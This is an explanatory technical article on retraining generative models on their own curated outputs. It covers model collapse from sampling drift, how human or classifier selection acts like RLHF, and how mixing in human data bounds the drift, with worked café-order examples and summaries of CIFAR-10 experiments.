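# Retraining generative models on their own outputs after people select or edit them

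## How a model comes to be trained on its own outputs, and what happens when nobody selects

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs or web pages, and produces new items that resemble them. People post many of those items online, and developers take much of their training data from the web, so some of what one model produces ends up in the training set of a later one. In a self-consuming loop, developers repeatedly retrain a generative model on data that include the outputs of its earlier versions. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found that LAION-5B, a web-scraped dataset that developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, already contained images made by four older generators.

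### One round of the loop

One cycle of the loop, called a round, runs as follows.

1. The current model generates a batch of outputs.
2. People, or a program standing in for them, decide which outputs to keep. This is curation. They may also change an output before passing it on, which is editing.
3. The developer may mix in reference data, meaning human data or samples from an initial model. The fraction of the training set that comes from people is the human-data share, h. At h = 0 the model learns only from its own outputs.
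4. The developer trains the next model on the resulting set.

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible output. A model of café orders might give tea 70 per cent and coffee 30. Maximum-likelihood training picks the distribution that makes the training set most probable, out of all those the model can represent. If 60 of 100 recorded orders are for tea, the best fit gives tea 60 per cent.

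The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q. It is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outputs x drawn from P, and it is zero only when the two agree. The order matters. If P splits evenly between tea and coffee while Q gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.51 from P to Q but 0.37 from Q to P (with natural logarithms). Maximum-likelihood training amounts to minimizing the divergence from the data to the model. In a retraining loop, the data are the texts that got published, with no record of those the curators discarded. Riis (2026) concludes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that a later model recovers the distribution of the published texts, or the nearest one it can represent.

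Theorists describe the curators' taste by a reward r(x), a number that measures how much they like output x. A curator might give a sharp photograph 1 and a blurred one 0. Reward variance is the spread of this number over the model's outputs. It is zero when the curators like all the outputs equally, even if the outputs look nothing alike.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models curation as a choice of one output from K. The probability that the curator keeps output x, which has reward r(x), is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K outputs. If one sharp photograph has reward 1 and three blurred ones have reward 0, the sharp one is kept with probability e/(e + 3), or about 48 per cent, and each blurred one with probability about 17 per cent. The rule therefore allows for whim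 and error. With two outputs, it is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard description of paired comparisons.

### Where people do the selecting

The image generator Midjourney is the usual example. A user types a prompt into a public channel on the chat service Discord, the program returns four images, and the user picks a favourite to upscale (enlarge). Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded the channel's history to build *JourneyDB*, a dataset of 4,692,751 images with their prompts. According to Ferbach and colleagues, the dataset includes only upscaled images, so each one was chosen by a user from a set of four.

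JourneyDB doesn't fit the formula exactly. It has about 1.73 million distinct prompts, with an average of 2.7 images for each, so some users must have run a prompt again or kept more than one image. According to Midjourney's *Upscalers* help page, since version 5 the buttons U1 to U4 only separate an image from the grid, and enlarging it is a further step. One of the two current upscalers also adds new details, so it makes a small automatic edit after a person has chosen the image. Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB to test how well models understand generated images, and it becomes part of a loop only when someone trains a generator on it.

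The same project's team also took 3,200 images from each of 22 other generators, about 70,000 in total, and had 60 annotators discard those that did not match their prompts. The team used the remaining 45,803 only as a test set.

In other cases, a reward model selects the images. The LAION-Aesthetics datasets contain generated images chosen by a model trained on human ratings of earlier generated images. The raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, as Ferbach and colleagues point out, and their taste now determines what enters a much larger collection.

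People also select among texts that models generate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning chatbots, annotators compare two drafts and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward to those choices and then train the model to score highly on it, so the choices influence the model even if the chosen drafts never enter a training set. Riis describes selection outside the laboratories, in a public record where models write drafts and people choose what to publish. Editing means correcting a draft, whether a person does so before publishing it or an annotator does so for a developer.

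### The first collapse experiments

In the early experiments, nobody selected which outputs to train on. In a paper first posted in July 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces. They then trained each new model from scratch, using only faces generated by the previous one. They did the same for handwritten digits with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step.

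Alemohammad and colleagues measured quality (how many generated images look like real ones) separately from diversity (how much of the real images' variety the generated ones cover). Both fell within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. The team named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

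In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this on a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token stretch of the original text (a token is a word or part of one), had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation on those continuations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The distribution of outputs narrowed toward sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, but it also became less accurate, with a growing tail of text that the original model would never have written. To check whether repeated phrases were the cause, the researchers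 penalised repetition, which made perplexity even worse.

Researchers still use the paper's two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, which are the rare outputs. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with far less variance. For example, a model that generates café orders no longer produces the rare order for gooseberry cordial in early collapse, and may produce only orders for tea in late collapse.

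Two features of this experiment make its results harder to interpret. The prompts came from the original human text, so some human information re-entered at every generation. The team also generated text by beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so favours common phrasing, already a mild form of selection. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the experiment without human prompts and drew tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The decline still occurred, with perplexity rising from 47 to 102 over ten generations and 59 per cent of the rare words surviving.

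### What chance alone removes

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error: finite samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training procedures. Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse, and their effect is easy to calculate. Drift is the random loss of rare outputs that results from training each round on a finite sample.

If a form, such as a word or a style of picture, makes up a fraction p of the model's output, and the next training set consists of M items drawn at random from that output, each item misses the form with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^M. When M is 10,000, a form with a frequency of one in a thousand is almost certain to appear. A form with a frequency of one in ten thousand is absent 37 per cent of the time, and one with a frequency of one in a hundred thousand, 90 per cent. A model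 that estimates probabilities by counting then gives the missing form probability zero, and without outside data no later round can bring it back. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages with nothing selecting against them.

Riis shows that a form's expected frequency in the next round equals its current frequency. Forms become more or less common by chance, but one that disappears cannot return. The process ends when a single form fills every sample. This is an equilibrium, meaning that another round leaves the distribution unchanged.

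How long a form survives depends on how common it was in the original data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a word with c occurrences in the original data is still present after k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k). After 100 rounds, a word that began with 10 occurrences therefore has at least about a 10 per cent chance of still being present, one with 100 occurrences has at least about a 63 per cent chance, and one with 1,000 is nearly certain to remain.

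Drift also shrinks the variance of continuous outputs. In a simple case, each round fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to n numbers, then draws n new numbers from it for the next round to fit. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The estimate is therefore too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n, and after t rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t of its original value. With n = 100, about 37 per cent remains after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. With n = 10,000, the expected variance falls by only 1 per cent in 100 rounds. Gilestro gives the same factor for discrete outputs, where the shrinking quantity is the chance that two random outputs differ.

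Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate, so the average variance over many runs stays constant. But the variance in each single run still goes to zero with probability 1, as Shumailov and colleagues proved. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1. A long product of such factors is usually tiny but occasionally enormous, and the few enormous runs keep the average from falling. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes this argument against judging collapse by averages alone. For n = 100, the bound of Suresh and colleagues guarantees that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its starting value by about round 2,100 in at least 95 per cent of runs.

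Averages can also make the damage look worse than it is. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original data grows without limit, but *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that the distance settles at a finite value in almost every individual run. By the same analysis, however, the variance survives only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

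For a model that only counts words, drift explains nearly all the loss of rare words. Le trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on its own output for twelve rounds. The model lost four in five of its rare words. Resampling the word counts at random, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the share of surviving rare words to within 0.03 at every round.

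Neural networks follow the drift prediction less closely. In Le's OPT-125m experiment, 59 per cent of rare words remained, whereas drift predicted 33 per cent. This is probably because every generation restarted from the same pretrained weights, which hold words that the shrinking corpus has lost. Gilestro found that small sequence-generating networks collapsed more slowly than drift predicts because they spread some probability onto items absent from their training data. An image autoencoder collapsed faster than predicted because it concentrated on its most common outputs, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Because the sequence-generating networks can keep producing every form but at badly wrong frequencies, Gilestro measures their collapse by the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model rather than by counting the forms that survive.

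### Drift and selection

Selection is the systematic growth in the share of outputs that curators prefer. In the café model, suppose tea and coffee now each make up 50 per cent of orders, and a curator who gives tea a reward of 1 and coffee 0 repeatedly chooses between two random orders. A quarter of the pairs are all tea. Half are mixed, and from these the curator chooses tea with probability 0.73. Tea's expected share of the next training set is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.73, or about 62 per cent. Drift in a training set of a million orders would typically move tea's share by 0.05 of a percentage point, and would be equally likely to raise or lower it.

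A larger sample therefore weakens drift but doesn't affect selection. The 12-point gain appears whether people make a thousand choices or a billion, and the next round adds to it. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, under one fixed reward, the average reward keeps rising until it reaches its maximum.

Le separated the two forces experimentally by discarding half of OPT-125m's output in every round. When the discarded half was random, 57 per cent of the rare words remained after ten rounds, about the same as with no filter. When Le kept the half that the model rated most likely, 5 per cent remained, and the number of distinct three-word sequences per thousand words in the model's samples fell from 940 to 267. The two training sets were the same size, so the difference came from how the half was chosen. In the trigram model, keeping the likeliest half did no more harm than keeping a random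 half, because that model's likelihoods rank whole lines less sharply.

Selection can favour either typical or rare content. Alemohammad and colleagues biased their image generators toward clean, typical samples to imitate people picking the best ones. This preserved quality but made diversity fall faster. Le instead filtered the trigram model's output to favour samples rich in rare words. On Darwin's text, 56 per cent of the rare words survived twelve rounds with the filter, compared with 20 per cent without it. But perplexity on human text grew twelvefold with the filter and eightfold without it, because the filter also kept the errors that surrounded the rare words.

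## People pick the best of several outputs, and only those are used for training

In the café example, one round of choosing between pairs of orders raised tea's share from 50 to 62 per cent. Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens when round follows round. In the simplest version of their loop, the curators have one fixed reward r(x) and keep one output from every group of K. The next model learns only from the outputs they kept, so the human-data share h is zero. (The same paper also covers loops that include human data, which stay closer to their starting point.)

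The mathematics assumes that each round has unlimited data, which rules out drift, and that the model can represent any distribution and trains to the exact optimum. Under these assumptions, training brings the KL divergence from the data to the model down to zero, so the next model's distribution is exactly that of the kept outputs.

Training uses neither the reward nor the outputs that people rejected. In *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data*, Bertrand, Ferbach and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which also needs the rejected outputs. A developer who trains on curated images from the web may therefore be optimising for the curators' taste without intending to.

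### The update for one round

The formulas are shorter with a name for e^r(x). Call it the weight of output x, or w(x).

The next model's distribution follows in three steps.

1. The kept output may have come from any of the K places in the group. The places are interchangeable, so the probability that the kept output is x equals K times the probability that x is in the first place and the curator keeps it.
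2. The current model puts x in the first place with probability pₜ(x), where t is the number of rounds so far.
3. The curator then keeps x with probability w(x)/(w(x) + S), where S is the total weight of the other K − 1 outputs. S differs from group to group, so the formula needs the average over all groups the model might generate.

Multiplying these together gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x), where H(x) is the average of K · w(x)/(w(x) + S).

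H(x) is a growth factor. An output becomes more common if H(x) is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. In the café example, tea's factor is 1 when its rival is another tea and 2e/(e + 1), or 1.46, when its rival is coffee. These average to a growth factor of 1.23.

The growth factor depends on an output only through its reward and increases with that reward. It is always less than K, so when people choose between two outputs (K = 2), an output's share can at most double in one round. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularisation, because it limits how quickly the model can concentrate on high-reward outputs. The update multiplies probabilities, so an output with probability zero stays at zero, and curation can't introduce anything the first model couldn't produce.

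### Choosing from a very large group

The update becomes simpler when K is large. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by K turns it into w(x)/(w(x)/K + S/K). As K grows, w(x)/K shrinks to nothing. S/K approaches the mean weight of the model's outputs, by the law of large numbers. Call that mean mₜ. As long as it is finite, the update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / mₜ.

Each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r(x), then divides by mₜ so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

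Suppose a model has only two equally likely outputs, with weights 3 and 1. The odds in favour of the better one triple every round, from 1:1 to 3:1, then 9:1, then 27:1. The table compares this with smaller groups, using the exact formula for H(x). K = 4 corresponds to Midjourney's grid of four images.

| Round | Better output's share, K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
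| 1 | 62.5% | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 74.2% | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

A larger group of outputs speeds the process up, but only to a point. Even with a million outputs to choose from, this curator does not reliably pick a good one, because there are many worse outputs and each has some chance of being picked. The size of the differences in reward determines the maximum speed.

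### The equivalence with reinforcement learning from human feedback

Each large-K update multiplies the probability of x by e^r(x), so after t updates pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the initial model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this distribution also solves a standard RLHF problem.

In RLHF, the developer looks for a model π that has a high average reward but still resembles the initial model p₀. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π to p₀, where β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from p₀.

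The best π is the distribution q(x) = p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is because the objective equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to q. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals q. The distribution q matches pₜ exactly when β = 1/t.

Ten rounds of curation therefore have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty β of 0.1, and a hundred rounds the same effect as a penalty of 0.01. An RLHF developer chooses β and so controls how far the model ends up from the original, whereas in the loop nobody chooses the penalty and it weakens with every round. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection to RLHF surprising, since the loop uses ordinary maximum-likelihood training on the outputs the curators kept.

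The match is exact only under the assumptions above, with a very large K and a perfect learner. It also requires the RLHF reward to be the curators' own, but in practice developers estimate a reward from a limited number of comparisons. Still, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that language models produced less varied outputs after ordinary RLHF than before it. Ferbach and colleagues regard this as consistent with their theory, but note that it concerns a single round of tuning.

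### Why the average reward rises

The main lemma in the paper concerns the mean weight, mₜ. For very large K the proof takes a few lines. The mean weight in the next round is the sum of pₜ₊₁(x) · w(x) over all outputs. Substituting the update gives the sum of pₜ(x) · w(x)², divided by mₜ. That sum is the mean of the squared weight, which always equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Writing Vₜ for the variance of the weight,

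mₜ₊₁ = (mₜ² + Vₜ) / mₜ = mₜ + Vₜ/mₜ.

Each round, the mean weight rises by the variance of the weights divided by their mean. In the example with weights 3 and 1, the mean starts at 2 and the variance at 1, so the next mean is 2.5. The variance is then 0.75, and the mean rises by 0.3 to 2.8. The average of r also rises, because the growth factor is larger for outputs with larger rewards.

The reward variance can rise in early rounds. If the better output starts with a share of 1 per cent, almost all outputs have the same low reward and the variance is close to zero. The odds still triple each round, so the share goes to 2.9, 8.3, 21 and 45 per cent over the first four rounds. The variance grows in all four and declines only after the share has passed one half.

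For any finite K, Ferbach and colleagues prove an inequality instead of an equation. It needs a highest reward, r_max, with two properties: the initial model never produces an output with a reward above r_max, and it has some probability of producing outputs as close to r_max as one likes. Then

mₜ₊₁ ≥ mₜ + ((K − 1)/K) · Vₜ / e^(r_max).

The proof starts from an exact expression for the gain. For each group of K outputs, take every pair, square the difference between their weights, add up the squares, and divide by the total weight of the group. The average of this quantity over all groups, divided by K, is the rise in the mean weight. It is never negative, and it is zero only if no two outputs differ in reward. Two independent outputs have an average squared difference of 2Vₜ, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the total weight is at most K · e^(r_max). Putting these together gives the inequality.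 (The printed proof has the signs the wrong way round at this step, but the argument works once they are reversed.)

For the two-output example with K = 2, the inequality guarantees a rise of at least 0.17 in the first round. The actual rise is 0.25.

A rising average could still level off below the maximum, so the proof needs one more step. Some outputs have a reward within a small margin of r_max. If a group of K outputs contains k of these, they have at least k/K of the group's total weight, so the curator keeps one of them with probability at least k/K. Their overall share therefore never falls. While the mean weight is well below the maximum, this share keeps the variance above a fixed level, so the mean rises by at least a fixed amount each round. This can happen only a limited number of times before the mean is close to the maximum. The mean weight therefore converges to e^(r_max),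 and the variance of the weights converges to zero.

The requirement that the reward have a maximum matters. Suppose a model's pictures differ only in brightness, which follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the curators' reward is the brightness itself. With very large K, each round moves the whole curve up by 1 without changing its width, so the average reward rises forever while the reward variance stays at 1. Real images can't keep getting brighter because a pixel has a maximum brightness, which is why Ferbach and colleagues argue that a bounded reward is a reasonable assumption for images.

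### Where the loop ends

A distribution is an equilibrium of this loop if and only if all its outputs have the same reward. If two outputs with different rewards both have positive probability, the mean weight rises and the distribution changes. So even a model that copies human data perfectly moves away from them when it is retrained on its curated outputs, unless the curators like every item equally.

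The loop has many equilibria, including bad ones. A model that produces only mediocre pictures, all with the same reward, will continue to do so. The loop reaches the highest reward among the outputs the initial model can produce, which may be well below the reward of the best pictures people could make.

The convergence theorem shows which equilibrium pₜ approaches. In addition to the lemma's conditions, it requires the initial model to have a positive probability of producing an output with reward exactly r_max. Then pₜ converges to p_top, the initial distribution restricted to the top-reward outputs and rescaled to add up to 1.

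All top-reward outputs grow by the same factor in each round, since H(x) depends only on the reward. Their relative proportions therefore never change, so the KL divergence from p_top to pₜ is minus the logarithm of their combined share. In the two-output example, the divergence starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.004 after five rounds with very large K. The divergence from pₜ to p_top is infinite at every round, because pₜ always gives some probability to outputs that p_top excludes.

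When the condition fails, the distribution can keep narrowing indefinitely. In the earlier example, the brightness of the pictures has mean 0 and variance 1. If the curators now like a brightness of 2 best, with reward −(x − 2)²/2, then after t rounds with very large K, the distribution is proportional to the original bell curve times e^(−t(x − 2)²/2). The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and their precisions (one divided by the variance) add, so the precision after t rounds is 1 + t. The variance is 1/(1 + t), and the mean is 2t/(1 + t).

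After one round, the variance has halved and the mean is 1. After nine rounds the variance is 0.1 and the mean is 1.8, and after 99 rounds they are 0.01 and 1.98. The curve keeps narrowing but never settles into a distribution that the theorem covers, because a continuous bell curve gives any exact brightness a probability of zero.

This is much slower than the two-output case because there are always pictures almost as good as the best. In that case, the worse output's odds fell by a factor of three each round. Selection is still far faster than drift in a large sample. Over 100 rounds, this curator removes 99 per cent of the variance, whereas refitting to 10,000 samples a round removes about 1 per cent.

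### What kind of variety disappears

Under the theorem, the reward variance goes to zero, but the outputs can still differ from one another. Suppose a café model produces tea 40 per cent of the time, coffee 20, cordial 30 and water 10, and the curators give hot drinks a weight of 3 and cold ones a weight of 1. After three rounds with very large K, tea has 65 per cent and coffee nearly 33. In the end, cordial and water vanish, leaving tea at two-thirds and coffee at one-third, because those two keep their starting 2:1 ratio however long the loop runs.

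Ferbach and colleagues illustrate the same point with a mixture of Gaussian clusters in two dimensions. Their reward is at its maximum within a distance of 1 from any of four chosen points and declines outside those circles. A diffusion model retrained only on curated outputs converged to the predicted limit, with its outputs gathered in the four circles. The reward variance collapsed over four rounds, but the outputs remained spread across all four circles.

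How much diversity survives therefore depends on how many of the model's outputs tie for the top reward. A curator who only rejects blurred photographs, and is otherwise indifferent, leaves the sharp ones in their original proportions. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* describes a loop with one fixed reward as collapsing onto a narrow set of outputs, which is accurate if the curator has a single favourite. The paper argues that curating with several reward functions can reduce the loss of diversity.

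The indifference has to be exact, though. If one kind of sharp photograph has a reward just 0.01 higher than another, its odds grow by about 1 per cent each round when K is very large. The odds take about 230 rounds to increase tenfold, or about 460 when the curator chooses between two outputs. Such a small difference has little effect over a handful of rounds, but the slightly preferred kind eventually takes over.

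Drift also limits how long tied outputs can coexist. Curation neither favours nor protects any of them, so in a finite sample their proportions change at random, as they would without selection. A rare output that curators like very much can also be lost in the early rounds, if the sample happens to leave it out before selection has made it common.

The four images in a Midjourney grid all come from the same prompt, so the user compares images of the same subject, such as four butterflies. This selection would narrow the range of images produced for each prompt, while the users' choice of prompts would still determine the range of subjects. The theorems leave out prompts and treat the model as a single distribution.

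They also consider only one model that consumes its own outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* criticises this line of work for that restriction, since in practice models also train on one another's outputs. In addition, each round discards the data from earlier rounds. Ferbach and colleagues expect that keeping this data would make the loop more stable and might prevent reward variance from collapsing, but they left this to future research.

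### Experiments with classifiers as curators

In the experiments, a program replaces the people. It uses a formula or a classifier to compute a reward for each output, then makes a random choice according to the K-way rule. The experiments test whether a real network, with finite samples, limited capacity and imperfect training, behaves as the equations predict for an idealised learner. They can't show whether people choose in this way or whether their taste stays fixed.

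The simplest experiments used points in a plane. In one, Ferbach and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on eight Gaussian clusters. The reward was highest within a distance of 1 from the centre of one cluster and fell by 10 for each unit beyond that. In each round, the model generated 10,000 points, the program kept one from each pair, and a new model trained from scratch on the 5,000 winners. Over eight rounds, the outputs collapsed to the favoured cluster. Ferbach and colleagues made the reward flat around the centre because the theory predicts that the points would otherwise converge on a single spot.

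A second experiment used the "two moons" dataset, two interlocking crescents of points. A small neural network estimated the probability that a point belonged to the first crescent, and the reward was proportional to that probability. After a few rounds, only that crescent was left.

Drift can also eliminate clusters. Bertrand and colleagues show an uncurated run with eight clusters in which the model trained only on its own outputs for up to 100 rounds and stopped producing some of the clusters, a failure called mode collapse. But drift does not systematically preserve any particular cluster, whereas in the curated runs the rewarded region survived.

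For a more realistic test, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. They started with an image generator trained on the collection's 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and the program kept 2,500, using rewards computed by a classifier with 92.39 per cent accuracy on test images. If the groups did not overlap, each kept image was chosen from 20.

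Training this generator from scratch took 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so the team fine-tuned the previous round's model instead. Each fine-tuning run used a million images, counting repeats, so each of the 2,500 kept images appeared about 400 times. Unlike in the theory, the sample is small and the new model starts from the old one's weights.

In the first CIFAR-10 run, the reward was 5 times the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane. An image with a probability of 1 had a weight of e^5, or about 148, compared with 1 for an image with a probability of 0. Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the outputs collapsed to airplanes. The researchers chose the factor of 5, so the run is a poor guide to how quickly human taste would have the same effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a separate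 CIFAR-10 loop in which airplanes were also the preferred class, and their share grew round by round when curation was honest.

The second run is more informative about side effects. The reward was 15 times the classifier's highest probability for any class, so it depended only on the classifier's confidence, whichever class it chose. An image classified with complete confidence had 4.5 times the weight of one classified with 90 per cent confidence. Over 20 rounds, the average confidence rose, as the lemma predicts, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal.

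The imbalance arises because the classifier recognises some classes more reliably than others. Suppose two classes begin equally common, and 60 per cent of the images in the first receive the top score but only 30 per cent of those in the second do. According to the convergence theorem, the loop ends with twice as many images of the first class as of the second. Selection favours any trait that correlates with the reward, so it can favour one class even though nobody expressed a preference between them.

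Drift is unlikely to be the explanation. With 2,500 images per round, chance would move the share of a class that makes up a tenth of the outputs by about 0.6 percentage points in one round, or 2 to 3 points over 20 rounds. Chance would also favour different classes each time, but Ferbach and colleagues ran the experiment three times and the curves for each class differed little between runs. They conclude that biases could emerge or grow on a filtered internet even if the filter has no explicit connection to them.

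They also measured image quality with two common scores. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match, became much worse in both runs. But precision, which measures how many of the generated images look realistic, improved in both, and improved more when the reward was confidence. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the worsening in Fréchet inception distance to the unequal class proportions. In the airplane run, it stopped getting worse when the share of airplanes reached its maximum.

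## Selected outputs mixed with human data

Web-scraped training sets contain people's own work as well as curated outputs, so a loop without any human data is an extreme case. Ferbach and colleagues also study a loop that adds reference data in every round. A fraction h of each training set comes from a fixed reference distribution, p_ref, and the rest consists of curated outputs. The other assumptions stay the same. With H(x) as the growth factor from the previous section, the update is

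pₜ₊₁(x) = h · p_ref(x) + (1 − h) · pₜ(x) · H(x).

The first term prevents outputs from disappearing completely, as they can in the unmixed loop, because every output keeps at least h times its share of the reference data. If water makes up 10 per cent of human café orders and h is 10 per cent, water never falls below 1 per cent, however much the curators dislike it. The KL divergence from the reference data to the model is never more than −log h. Determining how common the curators' favourites can become is harder.

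### Higher reward at a limited distance

Ferbach and colleagues prove one theorem about the reward and another about the distance from the reference data, both assuming that the loop starts at p_ref. Their λ is the number of curated items per reference item, so h = 1/(1 + λ).

For the reward theorem, let m_ref and V_ref be the mean and variance of the weight e^r(x) in the reference data. From the first round on, the model's mean weight is at least

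m_ref + (1 − h) · h² · ((K − 1)/K) · V_ref / e^(r_max).

This is because each new model's mean weight is an average of m_ref and the mean weight of the curated outputs. Curation never lowers the mean weight, so the curated outputs' mean is at least m_ref. It is strictly higher if the curators prefer some of the reference data to the rest.

The formula understates the gain, especially when h is small, because its value shrinks to zero as the human data disappear, even though selection is then strongest. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves a better guarantee for very large K. After many rounds, the gain is at least (1 − h) · V_ref / e^(r_max), a bound that grows as h falls.

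The second theorem limits how far the model can move from the reference data. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the model to the reference data never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). In terms of the human-data share h, the condition is h > 1 − 1/K and the limit is log(h / (1 − K(1 − h))). The limit therefore applies only with more than 50 per cent human data for a choice between two outputs, 75 per cent for four, and 95 per cent for twenty.

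The proof uses only the fact that no growth factor exceeds K. If no output is more than R times as common in the model as in the reference data, then after one more round the ratio is at most h + (1 − h)KR. When (1 − h)K is below 1, repeating this step can't push the ratio above h / (1 − K(1 − h)). The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it is bounded too. When (1 − h)K is 1 or more, the argument gives no limit. The condition is therefore sufficient, but Ferbach and colleagues don't show that a loop with less human data must go wrong.

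The researchers repeated the runs on eight Gaussian clusters and on the two moons, using equal numbers of real and curated points (h = 50 per cent) and selecting one point from each pair (K = 2). These settings lie exactly on the boundary where the limit on the divergence becomes infinite. Over five rounds, the models produced more points in the favoured region but did not collapse to it.

The CIFAR-10 run used λ = 1/2, or two real images for each curated one, so h was two-thirds. The reward was again 15 times the classifier's confidence. This time the class proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. The Fréchet inception distance changed much less than in the run without human data, and precision still improved, but by less.

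Ferbach and colleagues do not state K for this run. A human-data share of two-thirds satisfies the theorem's condition only if K is 2. If each kept image was chosen from 20, the condition would require a share above 95 per cent.

### Two outputs and a steady supply of human data

The earlier example with two outputs shows where such a loop settles. One output has weight 3 and the other has weight 1, and people produce them equally often. If the better output's current share is q and K is very large, its share among the curated outputs is 3q/(1 + 2q). At equilibrium, another round leaves q unchanged:

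q = h/2 + (1 − h) · 3q/(1 + 2q).

This is a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is

q = [(1 − h) + √((1 − h)² + h)] / 2.

The table gives the result for several human-data shares, along with the corresponding values for smaller groups.

| Human-data share h | Better output's final share, K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 54.1% | 56.2% | 57.6% |
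| 50% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.9% | 92.7% |

The column for K = 4 shows no abrupt change at 75 per cent human data, where the KL theorem stops applying. Each reduction in human data gives the curators more of what they like and moves the model further from what people produce. The theorem's upper bound is also far above the actual divergence. For K = 4 and h = 90 per cent, it guarantees a divergence below 0.41, but the true value is about 0.0009.

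The loop approaches its equilibrium quickly. With half human data and very large K, the better output's share rises from 50 per cent to 62.5, 66.7 and 67.9 per cent over three rounds, then approaches the equilibrium of 68.3 per cent.

In the unmixed loop, the equivalent RLHF penalty β weakened with every round, but mixing in human data limits how far it falls. In the example, a loop with h at 50 per cent never moves further than about 0.7 rounds of unmixed curation would take it, which corresponds to a β of about 1.4. With h at 10 per cent, the limit is about 2.3 rounds, or a β of 0.43.

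### A formula for the equilibrium

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give the equilibrium for any finite number of outputs when K is very large. Their paper is mainly about tastes that change, but this result holds the taste fixed. If Z is the mean weight at equilibrium, an unchanged distribution p must satisfy

p(x) = h · p_ref(x) + (1 − h) · p(x) · w(x)/Z.

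Collecting the terms in p(x) gives

p(x) = p_ref(x) · h / (1 − (1 − h) · w(x)/Z).

Z must then make the probabilities add up to 1, and only one value above (1 − h) times the highest weight does so. The resulting distribution approaches that of the human data as h approaches 1 and concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward as h approaches 0, as in the unmixed loop.

The earlier café example had tea at 40 per cent, coffee at 20, cordial at 30 and water at 10, with weights of 3 for hot drinks and 1 for cold ones. When half the data is human, Z is 2.5, and the formula multiplies each hot drink's share by 1.25 and each cold drink's by 0.625. The loop settles at 50 per cent tea, 25 coffee, 18.75 cordial and 6.25 water. Drinks with the same reward still keep their original proportions, but the cold drinks no longer disappear.

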